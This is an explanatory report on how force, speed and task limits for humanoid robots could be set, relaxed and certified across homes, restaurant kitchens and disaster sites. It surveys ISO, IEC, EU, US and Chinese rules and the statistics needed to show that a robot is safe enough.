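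If a camera robot loses its link, it can usually stop or go back the way it came, although it may block a passage that rescuers need. A robot that is holding up a slab can't safely do either. If the incident commander had allowed it to use extra force, and its software returned to the household limit when the link failed, the robot would drop the slab on the person it was helping. Permission to use extra force therefore has to last until the robot reaches a safe state, even if nobody can renew it. The robot shouldn't start another lift in the meantime.

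### What the standard tests measure

The main tests for rescue robots measure how well the robots work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops the tests, and the standards body ASTM International publishes many of them. NIST describes them as agreed ways to measure a robot's capabilities that let buyers compare robots.

NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* includes a mobility test in which a robot follows a figure-of-eight path for at least 150 metres. The test measures the robot's average speed over increasingly difficult ground. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains* (2023) measures how long a robot can keep going over ramps that tilt it in different directions. Dexterity tests measure how well a robot can manipulate objects, and other tests cover its sensors and radio.

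NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* lists 50 methods under ten headings, one of which is safety. That heading alone doesn't establish that any of the methods measures safety to victims, since it could refer to the safety of the robot's operator or to features such as an emergency stop. The mobility and endurance results don't measure it either, because a robot could get the best time on the course and still knock loose bricks onto anyone lying below.

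Testing for this seems possible. Researchers could bury a crash-test dummy in rubble and ask an operator to free it with the robot. Sensors could record the force on the chest, how far the neck bent and how much debris fell. A rescue team would now have to guess a figure like the 5% injury risk in the trapped-person example, and repeated trials would give some basis for it.

Without such figures, people disagree about how much testing to require before using a robot, and Murphy has argued both sides. She normally considers it unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, because it might make things worse. But she also complains that people wanted standards for ground robots before buying them after 2001, that the standards are still unfinished, and that at some point "you've just got to start using them". She made an exception in 2007 at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, where six miners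 were trapped. The robot was new but combined existing technology. The exception is easier to defend because the robot was searching for the miners. A new robot meant to lift someone would need more testing.

### Who may relax a limit

The incident commander, who runs the whole response, is the best person to decide whether an emergency limit should apply at a site. They know about other victims, unstable walls and how soon a human crew can arrive, all of which affect the baseline. But they may know little about the robot and may not be able to see the person it has found.

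The operator has a better view of the victim, but is often exhausted. Murphy reports that responders may sleep in three-hour naps, and that one drone crew at Kilauea worked a full day and then got a call for a night shift. Operators also exceed their instructions. At Hurricane Ian, Murphy, Manzini and Peres found that one squad surveyed an area nobody had asked for, and another accepted a mapping job without the training to do it. These mistakes only wasted time or lowered the quality of a map, but a similar mistake with a robot strong enough to move a beam could kill someone.

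The maker knows more than anyone else about what the robot can do, but it can't know what a particular building will be like. It can set in advance how much force the robot may use in an emergency and specify which movements have been tested at that force. The robot is always at the scene, even when the link fails. But the limits are meant to restrain the robot, and they wouldn't be firm if it could lift them whenever it judged this necessary.

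In a workable arrangement, the maker would set an upper bound that nobody on site could exceed. The commander could switch on the emergency limit for a particular place and time, and the operator would decide whether to use it on a particular person. The robot could refuse or ask for confirmation, but it could not loosen any limit by itself.

The division would also make it easier to assign blame, a problem Battistuzzi and colleagues identify as unresolved. If a robot acting without supervision hurts someone, the fault might lie with the operator, the software developer or the manufacturer. Many countries protect rescuers from liability if they act reasonably and in good faith. Battistuzzi and colleagues don't suggest extending this protection to companies, and there is good reason not to, because a manufacturer has months to test a robot while a rescuer may have seconds to make a decision.

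### A household robot in a fire

This arrangement works less well in a private home. Suppose a household robot finds its owner unconscious while the kitchen is on fire. No incident commander has arrived, nobody is operating the robot, and the owner can't give it permission.

Without relaxing any limit, the robot can call the fire service, shout to wake the owner and anyone else in the house, and close the kitchen door to slow the smoke. It can also tell the dispatcher where the owner is and whether they seem to be breathing. If the fire is small and firefighters are two minutes away, it may be best for the robot to do no more than this.

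If smoke is filling the room, the robot may need to drag the owner out. If the owner weighs 70 kg and the coefficient of friction between their body and the carpet is 0.4, dragging them takes about 275 N. A 30 kg robot whose feet have a coefficient of friction of 0.6 can pull with only about 180 N before it slips, so it can't move them, whatever its safety limit. It might just be able to on a smooth floor with a blanket under the owner.

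A 66 kg humanoid could pull with nearly 390 N, which is enough to get the owner out of the smoke. But if it pulls with a single hold around the owner's back, the force exceeds the 210 N limit for steady contact there. Leaving the owner in the smoke is likely to be much worse than bruising them, so a rule that counts baseline risk (the risk if the robot does nothing) would allow the robot to pull.

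The main danger of such a rule is false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are a million of these robots and that 100 owners a year are unconscious in a fire. If the risks are the same as in the trapped-person example, the robots would save 20 lives and seriously injure five people. Now suppose that each robot also makes one mistake every 20 years, perhaps because someone has burnt the toast and the owner is asleep on the sofa. If the robots dragged the owner away in each of those 50,000 false alarms a year, with the same 5% risk, they would seriously injure 2,500 people.

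Simple checks could prevent most of these mistakes. The robot could act only if both a smoke alarm and a heat sensor went off, and it could shout at the owner first, which would wake most people who are merely asleep. If the checks removed all but one in 1,000 of the false alarms, the rest would cause an expected two or three serious injuries a year, and the rule would do much more good than harm.

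When setting up the robot, the owner could permit it to drag them out of a fire if these checks succeed. The maker would have to write the rule and test the movement. If the phone works, the dispatcher should be able to tell the robot to wait or go ahead. Otherwise, the robot could act on the owner's permission. It would still have to recognise the situation correctly, but it would not be deciding how much force an emergency justifies.

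A fire can also cut power to the internet router. If the robot's planning model runs in a data centre, the robot may then be unable to work out how to move the owner, even if it has permission. The software for dragging someone out would have to run on the robot, and the maker should test it with the router switched off.

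## One limit for every setting or a separate limit for each

The household robot in the fire needed one limit for everyday use and a looser one for pulling its owner out of the smoke. Regulators could write a single limit that applies everywhere, a separate limit for each setting (such as homes, restaurant kitchens and disaster sites), or a separate limit for each task, which would require the robot to recognise the task itself.

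### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and the operating domain

Machine safety rules start from the intended use, which the maker describes in the instructions. They also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a screwdriver is not meant for opening paint tins, but so many people use one that way that its maker should expect it.

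An operating domain also requires evidence that the robot is safe there. A maker might intend a robot for every home in Europe but have shown it to be safe only in forty adults-only flats.

A screwdriver has few uses, so its maker can think through most of the ways people will misuse it. This is harder for the maker of a general-purpose robot. If the manual gives the intended use as "household tasks", almost nothing counts as misuse, and the robot has to be safe at everything. If the manual lists ten chores, owners will predictably ask for others, and the maker has to make those safe too or make the robot refuse them.

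A robot can go from a permitted task to a forbidden one to an emergency without leaving the property. Suppose the manual allows cooking indoors and forbids using power tools and lifting people. The owner asks for chips, which the robot has to fry in a pan of hot oil. This counts as cooking, though the maker may not have tested deep-frying. The owner then climbs a ladder in the garage, asks the robot to pass up a running hedge trimmer, and falls. The owner is now unconscious beside a puddle of petrol, and the manual forbids the robot to move them. The maker could have foreseen all of this, since people fall off ladders.

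### One limit everywhere

The three designs are easier to compare on a single robot. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same humanoid model for three jobs. The robot weighs 66 kg, the average in the IEEE study group's survey. It carries tea past a toddler at home, moves hot oil in a restaurant kitchen, and drags an unconscious man out of a damaged building.

The best argument for one universal limit is that the robot never has to work out where it is, who is present or what it is doing, which robots often get wrong. The maker can test each model once. The limit still applies when the owner sells or lends the robot, and nobody can loosen it by declaring an emergency.

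It is hard to choose one limit that suits every setting. The contact formula for an adult's chest limits a walking robot of this weight to about 0.35 m/s near people. At that speed, crossing a 4 m kitchen takes about 11 seconds instead of 4. A robot that makes 300 crossings in a shift would lose more than half an hour, which a restaurant might accept. But in the house fire, the 210 N limit for the back would be too low for the robot to drag the man out. Regulators could raise the universal limit to 300 N, but then every home robot would be allowed to press that hard on a toddler, even though most of them will never perform a rescue.

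Regulators could avoid setting a numerical limit by adopting a universal principle, such as "do not leave people worse off than if the robot had done nothing". This principle fits homes, kitchens and disaster response, but no instrument can check whether a robot follows it. Somebody would have to estimate the harm in each setting, so regulators would still end up with separate limits.

A universal limit makes more sense as an outer bound, a force that no robot of a given model can exceed in any setting. Some duties could also be universal because they don't depend on who is nearby. Every robot could be required to accept a stop command from an authorised person, move to a safe state, and keep a record of what happened.

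### A limit for each setting

The main advantage of a separate limit for each setting is that much of what makes a robot dangerous is known before it arrives. For example, a restaurant can expect trained adults in its kitchen. Restaurants and disaster sites also have somebody in charge who can enforce a limit, and restaurants have inspectors. The evidence is easier to collect because a maker can test the robot in fifty restaurant kitchens and make a claim about restaurant kitchens only.

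Under this design, each of the three jobs can have a workable limit, and the robot would not have to judge which one applied. The home limit could keep hot drinks away from small children, the restaurant could let the robot move faster in a marked lane, and the commander could authorise 300 N at the damaged building.

The weakness is that "home" covers very different places. One home may have a healthy adult living alone, while another has newborn twins and a grandmother with brittle bones. If six yes-or-no facts matter (a small child, a frail adult, a pet, stairs, a gas hob and power tools), there are 64 kinds of home. Nobody will write 64 standards, but each fact can have its own rule. A household with a small child and a gas hob would get two extra rules, and the owner could answer all six questions when setting up the robot.

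The answers would go out of date when grandchildren came to stay. The robot could tighten its limits when it saw a child, and only a person could loosen them. This would protect the child if the robot noticed the child in time and could still safely finish what it was doing.

### A limit for each task

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home where general-purpose robots carry bowls of applesauce and pots of coffee between kitchens, supply closets and residents' rooms. A robot passes through all three settings in a minute or two, and the coffee can scald someone in any of them. It therefore seems natural to attach the limit to the task of carrying hot liquid. The same limit would then apply in a café, a garage, or a tent where volunteers hand out tea after an earthquake.

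A robot can often follow the rules for separate tasks at the same time. Suppose the rule for carrying hot drinks limits braking to 0.5 m/s² and the rule for passing a toddler requires the robot to brake to a stop within 0.25 m. Ignoring reaction time, a robot carrying a hot drink past a toddler can satisfy both by slowing to √(2 × 0.5 × 0.25), or 0.5 m/s.

Separate limits work only if the robot recognises the task. If it did 400 tasks a day and identified 99.5% of them correctly, it would apply the wrong limit twice a day. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, such as treating cold tea as hot, but it would be harmful to confuse dragging an unconscious man out of a building with dragging a sleeping man off a sofa, which looks much the same.

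| | Tea past a toddler | Hot oil in a restaurant | Unconscious man in a damaged building |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit everywhere | Softens collisions but does not prevent scalds | Slow, and does not prevent burns from oil | Robot may not pull hard enough |
| A limit for each setting | Works until the household changes | Works if the employer enforces it | Works if the commander has authorised the force |
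| A limit for each task | Works if the robot recognises the tea and the toddler | Works if the robot recognises the oil | Robot must tell a rescue from an assault |

These designs work better together than alone. The division of authority suggested for disaster sites could apply everywhere. The maker would set an outer bound, and a responsible person would choose lower limits for each place. Rules for particular tasks could then tighten those limits, for example when the robot recognises tea, but never loosen them.

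### Grading the robot or approving the job

Regulators already differ on this question. In February 2026 China's industry ministry released a framework for humanoid standards that includes five levels of robot intelligence. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* explains that a robot keeps its level wherever it works. By contrast, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, which the United States has adopted as a national standard, replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because a robot that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another in the same building. A new task or workspace therefore needs a new assessment.

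Separate limits are more accurate, but someone has to do an assessment for each one. In a factory, the engineer who installs the robot does this. A home robot that does 40 chores in six rooms, for three kinds of household, would need 720 assessments and has no such engineer, so the maker would have to assess groups of similar chores in advance.

An intelligence level is easier to use because a buyer can read it off a label, but it is not a safety limit. A robot that can fry food can also spill hot oil, so a higher level may mean more ways to hurt someone.

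### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO 13482 is the closest thing to an international safety standard for home robots. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers. *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, from Britain's standards body, BSI, gives examples of what these robots might do, such as carrying drinks, picking things up from the floor, helping someone out of a bath and combing hair. The 2014 edition therefore covers many of the jobs people now want a general-purpose robot to do. However, it sorts them by type of robot, and the same humanoid could be a mobile servant when it carries drinks and a physical assistant when it helps someone out of a chair.

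The edition applies to users of any age or ability, as long as they use the robot as intended or in reasonably foreseeable conditions. In 2014, two years before the factory contact limits came out, ISO warned that there were no complete and internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts.

The revision covers service robots in general, for home or business use, so it more clearly includes restaurant robots. ISO's 2024 draft excludes robots that are toys or medical devices, fly or travel on water, or move faster than 20 km/h. It also excludes industrial robots, cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards, and robots for military or "public force" use. The last exclusion probably covers police robots, but it is less clear whether it covers robots used by fire brigades.

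The draft also applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them is within its scope, so a maker can't avoid the standard by selling the same humanoid to factories as well as households. But that clause alone does not determine which limits apply when the robot walks from a living room into a workshop.

Another clause, "Autonomous decisions and actions", covers safe design, protective measures, information for users, and verification and validation. The committee therefore treats a bad decision as a hazard that makers must design against and check for. The clause takes up less than two pages, while the annex on how reliably safety functions must work takes up about 17. Two pages may be enough to require makers to consider wrong decisions, but they are hardly enough to describe tests for the thousands a general-purpose robot could make.

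The draft also leaves much else to the manufacturer. For example, it defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits. The draft's closest equivalent to an operating domain is its clause on limits to operational spaces, which has an annex of examples, but limiting where the robot may go doesn't restrict what it does there.

ISO has apparently not published the revision yet. It listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase in mid-June 2026, and no announcement of publication had appeared by early December. The 2014 edition therefore still seems to be current, though companies are about to deliver humanoids to private homes. Sárosi also found, across the research literature, that key safety standards have adapted more slowly than the technology.

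### Lee's criticism

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision avoids the hardest part of living with a robot. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee says the revision identifies hazards and tells makers to assess risks, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between a person and a robot.

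These hazards arise because the robot and the person keep changing each other's behaviour. For example, a resident who has learned that the robot always stops may no longer look before stepping in front of it. An old man who gets used to holding the robot's arm for support may reach for it when it isn't there and fall. The robot could pass every collision test in a laboratory and still contribute to either accident.

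Lee also asks whose behaviour counts as normal. A stopping distance based on a healthy adult's walk may not suit somebody who shuffles or turns suddenly. A committee has to choose a reference person, and Lee says that older adults, the main intended users of many care robots, are not systematically represented in the working groups that make the choice. Lee's criticism seems right, and the lack of representation would be easy to fix.

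Lee is right that no fixed set of tests binds everyone, although a companion report from ISO does describe methods for testing robots against ISO 13482. The maker chooses which tests to run and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable. The criticism about lack of enforcement is weaker, because governments normally enforce standards. The ISO committee does not appear to have replied publicly.

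Lee's view also counts against a narrow operating domain. Lee argues that a robot that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. This is a good argument against treating homes like factories, but a weaker one against restrictions in general, since a robot that may not carry hot liquids can still do the laundry. A maker could also start with adults-only homes and extend the domain as it collected evidence.

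### A common standard and a household standard

ISO is also working on something closer to a single limit for every setting. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes ISO 25874, a working draft of requirements common to service and industrial robots. ISO 25874 belongs to a class of standards that each cover one aspect of safety across many kinds of machine. If one of these conflicts with a standard for a particular kind of machine, the more specific standard takes precedence, so ISO's system already combines general rules with specific exceptions.

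The draft leaves out a great deal:

| What ISO 25874 excludes | Example it would affect |
|---|---|
| Lifting or transporting people | Helping a care-home resident into bed |
| Specific hygiene requirements | Handling raw chicken in a restaurant |
| Dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids | Possibly, a vat of frying oil |
| Explosive atmospheres | A gas leak in a collapsed building |
| Nuclear environments | A reactor building such as those at Fukushima |
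| Severe conditions, such as extreme climates | A search in Arctic cold |

It also leaves out robots that ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 already cover. These exclusions are reasonable, since a robot that might ignite gas needs special motors and seals that would be a waste of money in a living room. But they mean that the common standard doesn't cover some of the most dangerous work in all three settings.

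The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical products, is preparing a standard for a single setting. BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is a British consultation draft of IEC 63682, dated January 23. Two international bodies may end up with separate standards for household robots, and their committees would then have to make sure the standards agree. A maker can't follow both if one requires the robot to freeze when it detects a fault and the other requires it to sit down.

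### European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is the most important of these rules because makers have to follow it. It replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. Makers must assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and may not sell a machine that fails the essential safety requirements.

Under the 2023 text of the regulation, the control systems of machines with some autonomy and "self-evolving" behaviour must not make the machines act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This puts something close to an operating domain into binding law, but it is hard to apply to a robot sold to do tasks that nobody has defined in advance. Defining the task as "housework" would exclude very little, while defining it as a list of chores would require the robot to refuse everything else. An outside body must also assess safety functions that rely on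 self-evolving machine learning, which adds a standard of proof before release, though a maker might argue that a model no longer evolves once its training has ended.

The regulation does not set a general force limit for robots. Makers usually show that they meet its requirements by following a recognised standard. The ISO 13482 draft has an annex that matches its clauses to the regulation, which suggests that the drafters expect the regulation to apply to service robots. But the regulation exempts household appliances that certain other electrical and radio laws cover, and it is unclear whether a home humanoid counts as one. If it does, those laws and the EU's general rules on consumer products would apply instead.

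The EU's AI Act now has less direct effect on robots than lawmakers first planned. The act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, changed both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the amendment removed machinery and AI-powered safety components from the act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead.

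Ståhl and Romani worry about the gap in the meantime. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Nobody gets a warning, and there is no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave such a system outside the high-risk category. A robot that uses AI to spot a toddler could be left out for the same reason.

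Other dates in the AI Act still matter for some robots. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028, as the compliance date for high-risk AI built into products covered by the other safety laws on the act's main list. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from December 2, 2027. These include systems for emergency medical triage, so a disaster robot that decides which victims medics should treat first could be covered, but one that only carries stretchers probably would not be.

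The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if nobody can prove that the manufacturer was careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is for, and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. If the technology is too complex for an injured person to prove a defect, a court can sometimes presume one.

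This law applies in homes, kitchens and disaster sites, but it doesn't specify in advance what a robot may do. If a robot scalded a child, a parent could sue, and a court would then decide whether the robot should have kept its distance. The risk of paying compensation gives makers a reason to be careful but less guidance than a rule would, and the first judgments about humanoids may take years.

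### American law

No American agency has to approve an ordinary home robot as safe before it goes on sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards, but it must normally rely on voluntary ones if they would reduce the risk enough and most companies would follow them. The commission has no mandatory standard for humanoids. If a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the commission, generally within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall.

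This system works reasonably well for a toaster that catches fire, because the defect is in the product and the maker can replace a part. It is less clear what counts as a defect in a robot that carried tea safely a thousand times and then walked too close to one child. A maker can send new software to every robot overnight, which makes a recall much easier, but someone still has to check that the new version is safer.

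A restaurant kitchen comes under workplace law instead. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. That duty also covers some rescue workers. It protects only employees, so customers and trapped victims rely mainly on the right to sue under state law.

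### China's planned mandatory standards

China is moving towards binding rules specifically for humanoids. On December 2, 2026, the industry ministry (MIIT) proposed to start writing nine mandatory national standards. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), is open for public comment from December 3 to 9. No maker has to follow the standards yet, but once China adopts a mandatory standard, companies may not sell products that fail it.

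The ethics standard has had the most attention. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that it is meant for humanoids in close contact with people, including those used for home companionship, elderly care, childcare and public services. Much of it concerns privacy and emotional dependence, but one rule bears on physical injury and would require the user to actively confirm any intimate physical contact. Each robot would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter, which would help investigators trace a robot that hurt someone.

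The contact rule governs actions in context, and its effect depends on what "intimate" means. If the word covers washing or lifting someone, the rule would prevent a robot from grabbing a frail resident who wasn't ready. A resident with dementia may be unable to confirm anything, so the standard will need a way for a carer to answer for them. It will also need an exception for someone unconscious in a fire, who can't confirm either.

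The other eight standards may matter more for injuries. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, lists their subjects as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. Limits on force and speed would naturally belong in the mechanical safety standard, and would be relevant to accidents such as the kicks at Chinese parks and museums. Stan also reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. These companies know the machines best, but they also have an interest in rules that their current products can pass.

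China is also preparing rules for single settings. *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026) describes planned industry standards for humanoids in electrical substations and appliance factories. Humanoids are wanted in substations because wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points. The appliance-factory standard mainly covers how to measure the robots' performance. A draft guideline for the whole field sets a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

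Separate guidelines from China's science ministry apply to research and development. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers should provide for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end what a robot is doing. This requirement is one of the few that could apply to any robot in any setting. The option to adjust matters most for a robot that can't safely stop, such as one holding up a slab.

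### Which rules reach which setting

The table shows the rules as they stood in early December 2026. For rules that exist only as drafts or plans, the kind of line is a judgment based on their scope and subject.

| Rule | Status | Kind of line | Settings it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Voluntary | Mainly intended use, with general requirements on motion and force | Home |
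| ISO 13482 revision | Final draft | The same, plus a clause on autonomous decisions | Home and restaurant; disaster sites unclear |
| ISO 25874 | Working draft | Common requirements, probably including physical bounds | Parts of home and restaurant work; little disaster work |
| IEC 63682 | Draft | Requirements for one setting | Home |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Operating domain, and proof before release for some AI safety functions | Restaurant and most disaster work; home unclear |
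| EU AI Act | Machinery safeguards due by August 2028 | Proof before release | Mostly indirect, through the Machinery Regulation |
| EU product liability | Applies to products sold after December 9, 2026 | None in advance; courts judge after an injury | All three |
| US consumer-product law | In force | None specific to humanoids; reporting and recalls | Home |
| US workplace law | In force | None specific to robots; a general duty | Restaurant staff and some rescuers |
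| China's nine mandatory standards | Proposed | Rules in context for ethics; probably physical bounds for mechanical safety | Home and care; others depend on the final scope |

ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for robots that need power to keep their balance, would add requirements about falling, but only for robots in workplaces closed to the public.

A maker that wants to sell the 66 kg humanoid in Europe in 2027 has a strong reason to define the robot's task narrowly. It could include fetching, carrying and tidying in homes, and exclude handling hot oil and lifting people. This would be sensible for a first product and much easier to defend in court than a promise that the robot can do anything. But the maker would then have little reason to develop and test a way of dragging someone out of a fire, because an untested rescue could bring a lawsuit and a robot that only calls the fire service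 probably would not. A regulator that wanted home robots to help in fires would have to ask for that ability explicitly and specify how makers should test it.

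## How much evidence would show that a robot is safe enough

Any safety test needs a pass mark, such as fewer than one serious injury in a million hours of work. The rarer the injury, the longer a maker must test to show that its robot meets the mark. For the worst injuries, this takes far longer than any maker could test before selling its robots.

### Errors and injuries

Rachman and colleagues describe a 99% reliable robot that makes 100 errors a day. A tester could measure that error rate in an afternoon but would learn little from it about injuries. If the robot works ten hours a day, it makes ten errors an hour, or ten million in a million hours. It can meet a target of one serious injury per million hours only if no more than one in ten million of its errors seriously hurts someone.

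Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% would remove nine errors in ten, but it might not prevent any injuries if the remaining errors were the dangerous ones. Chang and colleagues found that one model did more harm after extra training made it better at its tasks. A standard of proof therefore has to be based on the number of injuries rather than the number of errors, even though serious injuries are rare.

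### The rule of three

Suppose a robot causes serious injuries at an average rate of r per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n hours without a serious injury is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If n hours pass without an injury, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that

r < 3/n

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A robot with a true failure rate of 3/n would complete n trials without a failure only about one time in 20.

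Agility Robotics' humanoids have logged 65,000 hours, but Claims Journal gives no injury count for them, and the company does not appear to have published one. If the robots seriously injured nobody, the upper limit on their rate of serious injury is 3/65,000, or about one in 22,000 hours. At that rate, 82,000 home robots (the number of humanoids projected to ship in 2026) would seriously injure nearly 14,000 people a year if each worked ten hours a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to show it. Verdict also gave the same figure before Agility unveiled Digit 5, so the hours come from earlier models, which worked behind barriers.

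Showing that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without one. The table applies this rule to four kinds of injury, using invented targets and assuming that each robot works ten hours a day.

| Injury | Target | Hours needed without one | 100 test robots | 82,000 robots in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 days | Minutes |
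| Injury that needs a doctor | One in 50,000 hours | 150,000 | 5 months | 2 hours |
| Serious injury | One in 1 million hours | 3 million | 8 years | 4 days |
| Death | One in 100 million hours | 300 million | Over 800 years | 1 year |

A maker could collect the evidence in the first two rows before release. The rest would come quickly from the fleet, but only after customers have the robots. If the robots caused serious injuries at ten times the target rate, they would seriously injure about 30 people during those four days.

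A robot would also have to be much safer than the target to be likely to pass. If its true rate were exactly one serious injury per million hours, it would cause an average of three in three million hours and have only a 5% chance of causing none. To have a 90% chance of causing none, it would need to be about 28 times safer than the target. A robot that caused one injury could still pass, but the maker would then need 4.7 million hours instead of three million to show the same rate.

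### When old hours stop counting

The rule of three applies only if the robot keeps working in similar conditions. Suppose it spends 1% of its time carrying hot liquids, or 30,000 of its three million hours. If nobody is scalded in that time, the upper bound on the scald rate is one per 10,000 hours of carrying. For a café that uses the robot to carry coffee all day, that bound is 100 times higher than the overall figure of one per million hours. For a new task, such as lifting people, there would be no evidence yet.

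The robot also has to stay the same while it collects these hours. Strictly, every software update restarts the count, so a test fleet of 100 robots with monthly updates would collect only 30,000 hours on each version. If separate programs handle folding laundry and carrying tea, a maker could reasonably argue that an update to one doesn't affect the other. But if one learned model does both, training it on laundry may also change how it holds a mug. Agility Robotics says it changed Digit's safety functions between generations, so the company's hours have a similar problem.

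Finally, the hours have to be independent, which they aren't when thousands of robots run the same software. Suppose a model mistakes lit candles for ornaments. Four days without an accident in June wouldn't reveal this mistake, and on Christmas Eve thousands of robots might make it within a few hours. Adding robots increases the hours much faster than the variety of situations. A maker would learn more from a year with 1,000 robots in very different homes than from four days with 82,000, although the total hours are similar.

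### Why a brake can have a failure rate

Engineers calculate a braking circuit's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, rather than running the circuit for millions of hours. This method belongs to functional safety, the discipline that sets a maximum rate of dangerous failure for safety-related controls. One common scale has five performance levels, from a to e, with e the strictest. Level d, the rating of Digit's safety controller, means between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

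Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relay sticks shut once in 100,000 hours, which is too often for level d. An engineer fits two relays, either of which can cut the power, and adds a self-test that checks for a stuck relay every eight hours. If the relays fail independently, both will stick between two tests at a rate of (10⁻⁵)² × 8 per hour, or less than once in a billion hours. But some faults, such as overheating, can disable both relays together. If 2% of faults do this, the stop fails at a rate of about 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in five million hours, which is within level d.

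This works because manufacturers have tested thousands of identical relays until they wore out, and a relay behaves much the same in a kitchen as in a warehouse. A learned controller fails when it meets a situation it handles badly, not because it wears out, and a second copy would fail in the same situation. How often this happens depends on the home. If a person detector misses one person in 1,000 and encounters 20 people an hour, it misses someone every 50 hours. That is 20,000 times the maximum failure rate for level d. Most of those misses would be harmless, but there is no accepted way to work out how many.

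### Attempts to certify AI

Standards bodies are trying to close this gap. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives guidance on using AI inside a safety function, using a safety function without AI to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. A planned specification, TS 22440, will turn the same three subjects into requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Learned controllers do not yet have an accepted equivalent of a performance level.

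Guarding the AI with a simpler system is the most developed of the three options. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) applies it to heavy wheeled robots. A neural network normally drives the robot, but a conventional controller takes over if the robot strays too far from its intended path. If the disturbance is too severe for that controller, another layer shuts the robot down. This suits a wheeled vehicle because straying from a path is easy to measure and stopping is usually safe. When a humanoid misjudges whether a toddler can reach a mug, the error is hard to measure and stopping isn't usually safe.

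The chipmaker NVIDIA has gone further and put AI inside the safety function. Its Halos for Robotics, launched in 2026, can use fixed cameras and AI software to track people around a robot. A monitor checks for blocked cameras and for images unlike those the AI was trained on, such as images of a room after the lights have dimmed. When it detects either problem, the robot falls back on its own safety sensors. The final decision to slow or stop is made on a separate part of the chip with its own power supply.

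In NVIDIA's main example, a forklift loads a trailer. While the cameras show no workers in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's onboard safety sensors so it can work faster, and switches them back on when somebody enters. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. But if the AI misses a worker in a clear, well-lit image, the monitor may not detect the error, and the forklift will have no other protection. The chip's safety rating covers faults in the electronics, and NVIDIA does not report how often the AI misses people.

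Agility is having NVIDIA's laboratory inspect Digit's safety software and AI components before an outside agency certifies the robot. NVIDIA says six certification bodies recognise the laboratory. But the laboratory has a commercial interest in the result because it inspects products built on NVIDIA's own hardware and software, so the outside agency's decision should count for more.

Engineers normally write safety requirements by hand for each task, which is another obstacle. *ARGOS* (2026) introduces software that generates them from an open-ended instruction by breaking objects down into physical attributes and identifying what could go wrong. This could help with tasks that no engineer anticipated, but somebody still has to show that the robot meets the requirements.

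### Questions and simulations

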